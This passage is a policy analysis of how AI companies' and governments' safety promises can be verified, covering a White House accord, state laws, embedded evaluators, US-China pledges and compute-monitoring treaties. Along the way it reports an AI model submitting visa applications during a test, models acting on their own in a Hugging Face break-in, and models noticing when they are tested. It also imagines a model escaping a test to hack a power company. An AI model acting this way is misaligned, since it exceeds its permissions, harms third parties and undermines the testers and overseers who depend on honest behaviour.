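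At first the accord had no deadlines. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in October. It told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on dates.

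| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

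These dates make part of the accord easy to check, since a company either has an auditor on January 1 or doesn't. A deadline also seems to have helped in Seoul, where several companies published their safety frameworks just in time. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The board review is an even weaker commitment, because the White House said only that companies "will aim" to hold it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

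### Laws about published words

Companies can usually break a voluntary promise without breaking the law, but lying about whether they are keeping it can be illegal. American consumer law bans deceptive claims that matter to customers. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2020 that Zoom had for years told users its video calls had end-to-end encryption, when the company held keys that could unlock them. Ordinary users could not have checked this. Zoom settled without paying a fine but had to improve its security and submit to outside assessments every two years.

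The Zoom case concerned a claim about what the product already did. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company that meant to keep it and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. Enforcement also depends on who is in office. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the FTC.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so people who bought them can sue if its offering documents contained an important false statement, and they generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. This makes it risky for a company to exaggerate its safety practices in those documents. It also encourages companies to publish warnings instead of promises, because a warning doesn't commit the company to anything and makes it harder for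 investors to claim later that they weren't told of a risk. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Three newer sets of rules deal with frontier AI directly.

| Rules | What officials can enforce | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework, following it, and not making false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
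| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, plus reporting serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | Assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is more |

SB 53 comes closest to making a voluntary promise binding. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. Outsiders still can't see whether the developer follows the framework, but if a leak or an investigation reveals a breach, the attorney general can sue.

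Promises made outside a company's framework get less protection. Amodei announced the delay in pretraining in an essay, so starting early would not by itself violate Anthropic's framework. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic secretly began the run in December while telling the public that it was waiting for better safeguards, the state could argue that Anthropic had violated that ban.

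In an early dispute over a framework's wording, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it treated as "high" risk for hacking, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The watchdog could make its accusation because both the framework and the model's rating were public. A vaguer framework would have given it less basis for the accusation.

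Making promises legally enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be. A company that writes that it "may consider" a safeguard therefore takes less legal risk than one that writes that it "will" use it. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines alone are probably too small to matter much. A 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine is an expected loss of $100,000, which is trivial for a large developer, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. Some developers have weakened their promises to pause, but competition could explain this just as well as the law.

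New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

European law gives companies less reason to word their promises vaguely. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must still meet the AI Act's requirements and show its compliance another way. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can judge whether the measures are adequate as well as whether the company followed them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines, up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. But the public may see only a summary of each framework, so competitors learn less than the regulator does.

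Private plaintiffs are also testing these laws. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which relies mainly on a California law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its models acted on their own. But only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties.

None of these laws limits how fast a company develops AI. On September 3, 2026, the sponsors of the California and New York laws, and of a similar one in Illinois, asked companies to agree on a pace themselves through a jointly negotiated framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their reason was that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

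### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also come too late to catch harm a model does during internal use, and models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. A model's safety also depends partly on the procedures around it, such as whether the company monitors every internal use.

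In his September essay, Amodei gave embedded evaluators the job of checking that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, and called this the key step in making promises about pace verifiable. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But AI evaluators are there by invitation and lack a bank supervisor's legal powers.

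Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators, but by early December they had put rather different arrangements in place.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promised in September | Permanent access, equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams | "Employee level" access |
| In place by early December | A METR team with employee-like access; SecureBio and Accenture also engaged | Pilot projects with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
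| Publication | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | Apollo publishes two reports, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on October 15. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices.

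According to Nolan, Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic then redacted parts of METR's November report, the first under the new arrangement. The redactions are compatible with the promise if "editorial control" means changing the conclusions, but a reader who thought METR could publish whatever it found was mistaken.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with narrower projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement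 learning run to date. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had offered. The gap between the promise and the pilots is fairly clear, though OpenAI could still close it by expanding the program.

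One of OpenAI's rules limits what evaluators can do with information from employees. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator from Apollo that the company skipped a safety test. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the test records. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal. But OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. If it refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

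Access like this can make part of an unverifiable promise verifiable. To check Anthropic's delay, an evaluator could examine the company's training job records and chip use, then publish one sentence saying whether the run had begun. Competitors would learn whether Anthropic had kept its word without learning how it trains models. The sensor at the missile plant under the 1987 treaty worked on the same principle. In its November report, METR answered a broader question, how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and answering it well required much more of the evidence Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

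Even with full access, evaluators may not reach a clear answer. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. A promise not to start a run before a certain date is much easier to check than a promise to keep risk "acceptable", however many documents the evaluator can read.

Competitors also have to take the evaluators' word in place of the company's, and trust that the company showed the evaluators the right records. METR may be especially useful here because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has some direct experience with it. But METR can't tell one company what it learned in confidence at the other.

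Short projects leave gaps as well. Apollo's pilot will cover a third of a year. If its team could spot every breach during the pilot but none afterward, it would catch about a third of the breaches that happened at random times over the year, and none that a company postponed until the team had left. Permanent access would remove this problem, but evaluators stay only as long as the company lets them. If a company promised permanent access and then sent the evaluators home, outsiders could at least check that it had broken that promise.

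## What are AI pledges between states worth without inspection?

Outside evaluators can check a company's promise if the company lets them in. Governments have made many promises to each other about AI since 2023, but no government is known to have let another's inspectors check whether it kept one. The promises cover nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and the safety of the most capable models, and some would be much more tempting to break than others.

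### Human control of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define human control, so the statement is arguably consistent with a system in which a computer recommends a strike and a president has three minutes to approve it.

Neither country can see whether the other is keeping this promise. Each can count the other's missile silos by satellite, but human control depends on software and procedures inside command centers, which both governments guard closely.

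The promise restated existing US policy. The 2022 US nuclear strategy already required a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match it. The visible change in Lima was therefore in what China said. No public evidence shows that the United States or China redesigned a command system as a result. The US military still planned to use AI to sort information for nuclear commanders, which the promise allows. Pentagon reports describe China as building an early-warning system that would let it launch missiles before incoming ones landed. Launching that quickly would give China's leaders less time to exercise the control they promised to keep.

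The promise is still fairly easy to believe, because neither side has much reason to break it. A leader who let a machine decide whether to launch would give up power and risk a nuclear war over a software fault. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, both governments are probably dominant strategy doves, which hold back whatever the other side does. But some temptation remains. In the 1980s the Soviet Union secretly built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. Officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. A government that feared losing its leaders and its officers at once might want a system that could launch without that approval.

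### Declarations on military AI

Governments have more to gain from speed on the battlefield, where a drone that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Their promises about battlefield AI have been vaguer, and the major powers have become less willing to sign them.

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries endorsed, though not China or Russia. It called for careful testing, training for operators and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon had already adopted most of these measures. It issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and updated it a few weeks before the declaration was announced. American compliance is therefore weak evidence that the declaration changed anything.

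A separate series of international summits produced three further texts.

| Summit on military AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

Russia endorsed none of the pledges, and only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved quickly.

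Rivals can read each other's budgets, watch exercises and take apart drones that fall on a battlefield. But they may not be able to tell whether a person approved a particular strike, because the same drone may be able to attack with or without approval, depending on a software setting. The budgets show no sign of restraint. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time it had given them a separate budget line. That request didn't break any promise, since none of the declarations had asked countries to spend less.

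*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments agreed in Geneva on November 21 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. The decision commits governments to negotiate, so it can't yet have restrained any army.

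### Summit declarations on safety

A third group of pledges concerns the safety of AI in general. The first came from a summit at Bletchley Park in England.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text on safety | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To cooperate on understanding the risks of advanced AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work on thresholds for severe risks |
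| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organizations, including the United States, China and Britain | To cooperate voluntarily, largely on access to AI and its benefits |

A government could hardly break these promises, because none of them limits what it may build. But they did produce visible results. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which would probably not exist in that form without the summit. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the same time, and Japan, South Korea, Canada and others soon set up their own.

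Britain's institute was partly a relabeling of a task force to which the government had promised £100 million in April 2023, seven months earlier. The institutes in other countries are better evidence that governments influenced each other, since they followed the British and American examples within about a year. Such influence can fade. In 2025 the American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name, and the British one replaced it with "security".

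UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a stronger AI agreement, the "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Unlike the earlier declarations, it would include independent checks, but Britain has yet to persuade other governments to accept them.

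### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold a second round under Biden. The talks resumed in 2026 as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out American export controls on chips. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

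Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American name for the talks as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

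Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The incident channel was still an outline, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

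Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described their agreement in two ways, saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first version would ban weapons that already exist, such as the US Navy's Phalanx guns, which for decades have been able to detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a human approving each shot. The second could allow almost anything short of starting a war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

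In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

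By early December the two governments had created a forum, agreed to set up a channel and stated a principle. None of this had visibly changed what either country spent on AI. The channel could still be useful, because both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. The United States would want China to know that nobody had ordered the break-in. But a government that had ordered it would send the same message, so an alert would be most convincing if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything.

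### Amodei's ladder of agreements

In September, Amodei published a plan whose third step is more demanding agreements with authoritarian governments. By November, he was describing this step as cooperation with China on safety alongside continued export controls, and he welcomed the incident channel.

He ranks possible agreements by difficulty, and ABC News describes three levels. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. A harder one would require countries to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest of the three would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves.

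Whether any of these commitments could work without inspection depends on whether each side wants to show restraint if the other does, and on how much a side could gain from a secret breach. The ban on biological weapons has two entries because it covers two kinds of conduct.

| Promise | Would each side hold back if the other did? | Gain from a hidden breach |
|---|---|---|
| Stop public models from helping users make biological weapons | Probably, even if the other didn't | Very little |
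| Don't use AI in a state biological weapons program | Probably, but the Soviet Union didn't | Possibly a surprise weapon |
| Test models before release | Probably | Usually a few weeks' head start |
| Limit the speed of self-improvement | Unclear | Possibly a large and growing lead |

#### A ban on biological weapons

Neither government benefits when a chatbot helps a terrorist start an epidemic, since the disease could reach its own population. Each side can also check part of this promise by questioning the other's public models. But the leading Chinese developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, and users can then remove the safeguards. To keep the promise, China might have to stop some of these releases, or developers might have to leave dangerous biology out of the training data. That would burden Chinese companies more than American ones, which mostly keep their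 best models' weights private.

The Biological Weapons Convention already bans secret state bioweapons programs, with or without AI, and an AI pledge would add another promise that nobody could check. The policy analyst James Lewis calls the idea of an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality" in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026).

On September 23, Amodei nevertheless asked the UN Security Council to support a ban, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*. The next day, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged Trump and Xi to start work on the problem. It suggests that perceptions of what AI can do may create more danger than its actual abilities. If so, a pledge might help as it does in a stag hunt. A government that wrongly believed AI had made biological weapons practical might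 start a program for fear that its rival already had one. Joint tests of what models can do would address this fear more directly than a pledge.

#### Testing before release

Both countries have reasons to test models whatever the other does. If a model helps criminals break into banks, some of those banks will probably be in the country that built it. A state that skipped the tests would get its model to market a little sooner, but other countries could test the model themselves once it was on sale.

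A pledge to test AI models before release wouldn't apply to a government's or company's strongest model if it kept that model for its own use. Without this gap, the pledge would be a good candidate for going unverified. If the agreement also covered internal models, a hidden breach could gain much more, and outsiders would have nothing to test. Sharing the tests is also risky, since a good test for hacking ability can show a rival what to train for. Trump's opposition to global rules also makes a global standards body unlikely for now.

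#### A speed limit on self-improvement

A speed limit could be a waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days.

A longer wait restrains developers more, but it also makes cheating more rewarding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs 120 days to build each model and must then wait before starting work on the next. In two years it could complete about 6.1 cycles with no wait, 5.4 with a 14-day wait and 3.5 with a 90-day wait. Secretly skipping the wait would gain it less than one extra cycle if the wait were 14 days, and more than two and a half if it were 90. Researchers could continue with older models while they waited, which would reduce these gains, but the gains could be larger if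 each new model shortened the following cycle.

Amodei argues that countries would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War limits on missiles. This is reasonable if both sides comply. If only one does, the other keeps moving extremely fast, and its lead may keep growing. Satellites can't photograph a hidden lead in self-improving AI, and unlike a few hidden missiles, it might matter a great deal.

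The two governments may also want different limits. If each country slows by the same proportion, the United States stays ahead, which China may refuse to accept. A shared cap on capability would let China catch up, so the United States may reject that. They might still agree if they thought uncontrolled self-improvement endangered them both enough. Trump's remarks in September suggest that he cares more about keeping the lead.

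### What inspectors could check

The most detailed study of these questions is *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It deliberately assumes conditions that would make inspection difficult, including that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. The table shows its judgments on six kinds of agreement.

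| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
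| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Existing hardware is therefore good enough mainly for agreements to share things, and more is needed for agreements to hold back. A country can use satellites and intelligence to learn roughly how many data centers and power plants a rival is building, but not what the chips inside are computing. To find that out, Harack and colleagues propose installing monitoring devices in data centers. They also propose a separate data center that both countries have inspected and trust, which could check sensitive computations without revealing them.

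The presidents' pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions belongs in the bottom row of the table, which covers the kind of agreement that Harack and colleagues expect to remain the hardest of the six to verify. The two governments have publicly accepted a principle of that kind, but the data center rules that might become verifiable are not known to be under negotiation.

Engineers have started to build some of the equipment that inspections would need. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot in which devices copy the data passing through the network cables of a rack of AI chips, so that inspectors can later repeat some of the computing and compare results. Suppose a developer hid 300 forbidden jobs among its declared work. If inspectors repeated a random 1 percent of all jobs and recognized any forbidden one they repeated, they would have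 a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, or 63 percent if there were only 100. But they would find none if the developer ran the forbidden jobs on chips they didn't know about.

Amodo makes this equipment and would profit if governments bought it. The company Lucid Computing is running a more independent test, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results even when the monitoring fails.

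A waiting period would be harder to check than a ban on training. During the wait, the developer could let customers use the new model to write software but could not use it to write software for AI research, and the two uses would look much alike from outside. Inspectors might instead check that computers set aside for research run only older models, but they would still need to watch the other computers in case research had moved there.

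### Must verification come first?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to kill everyone, has drafted a treaty that depends on verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress toward such AI, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

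Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, roughly half the top speed of an Nvidia H100, 16 chips would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper limit. But a hundred hidden clusters working together efficiently could reach the upper limit in a week. The coalition would therefore have to find existing chips and track new ones as factories make them, using sales and electricity records, inspections and whistleblowers.

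The argument for these measures is that the American and Chinese governments don't trust each other. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Each government would want assurance that the other had no secret project, and Scher and colleagues think a promise alone can't provide it. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which is harder to monitor than chips because it needs less equipment.

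Two governments that fully accepted the institute's view of the danger would have little reason to cheat. Each would expect a secret superintelligence to kill its builders along with everyone else, so each would hold back whatever the other did. Verification is so important because neither government can be sure what the other believes. A government that puts the danger at 1 percent may take the chance to gain military dominance, while claiming to be terrified. This is a strong argument for verifying any agreement under which a secret lead could be decisive.

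The case for requiring inspection is weaker for promises that each side would mostly keep anyway. Insisting on it for those could delay useful agreements for years, because much of the equipment doesn't exist and governments dislike inspectors who might learn military secrets. Informal pledges can also lead to firmer agreements. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed, but a permanent ban on atmospheric tests followed. Scher and colleagues themselves propose building up to their treaty in stages, and admit that the political will for it does not exist.

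Starting with unverified pledges has risks. A government may point to a vague principle as evidence that it has dealt with a problem. Officials may trust a false promise, as some Western governments may have trusted the Soviet signature on the ban on biological weapons. These risks are smaller if the first agreements require something the other side can see, such as a named office that answers the incident channel at any hour, or a joint exercise with a simulated emergency.

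A real alert would be more informative than either. If China warned the United States that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, it would embarrass itself and reveal something about its technology. A government that used the channel only for appearances would probably keep quiet. Each such warning would therefore give the other side some reason to expect future ones, although neither side would know how many incidents the other had withheld.
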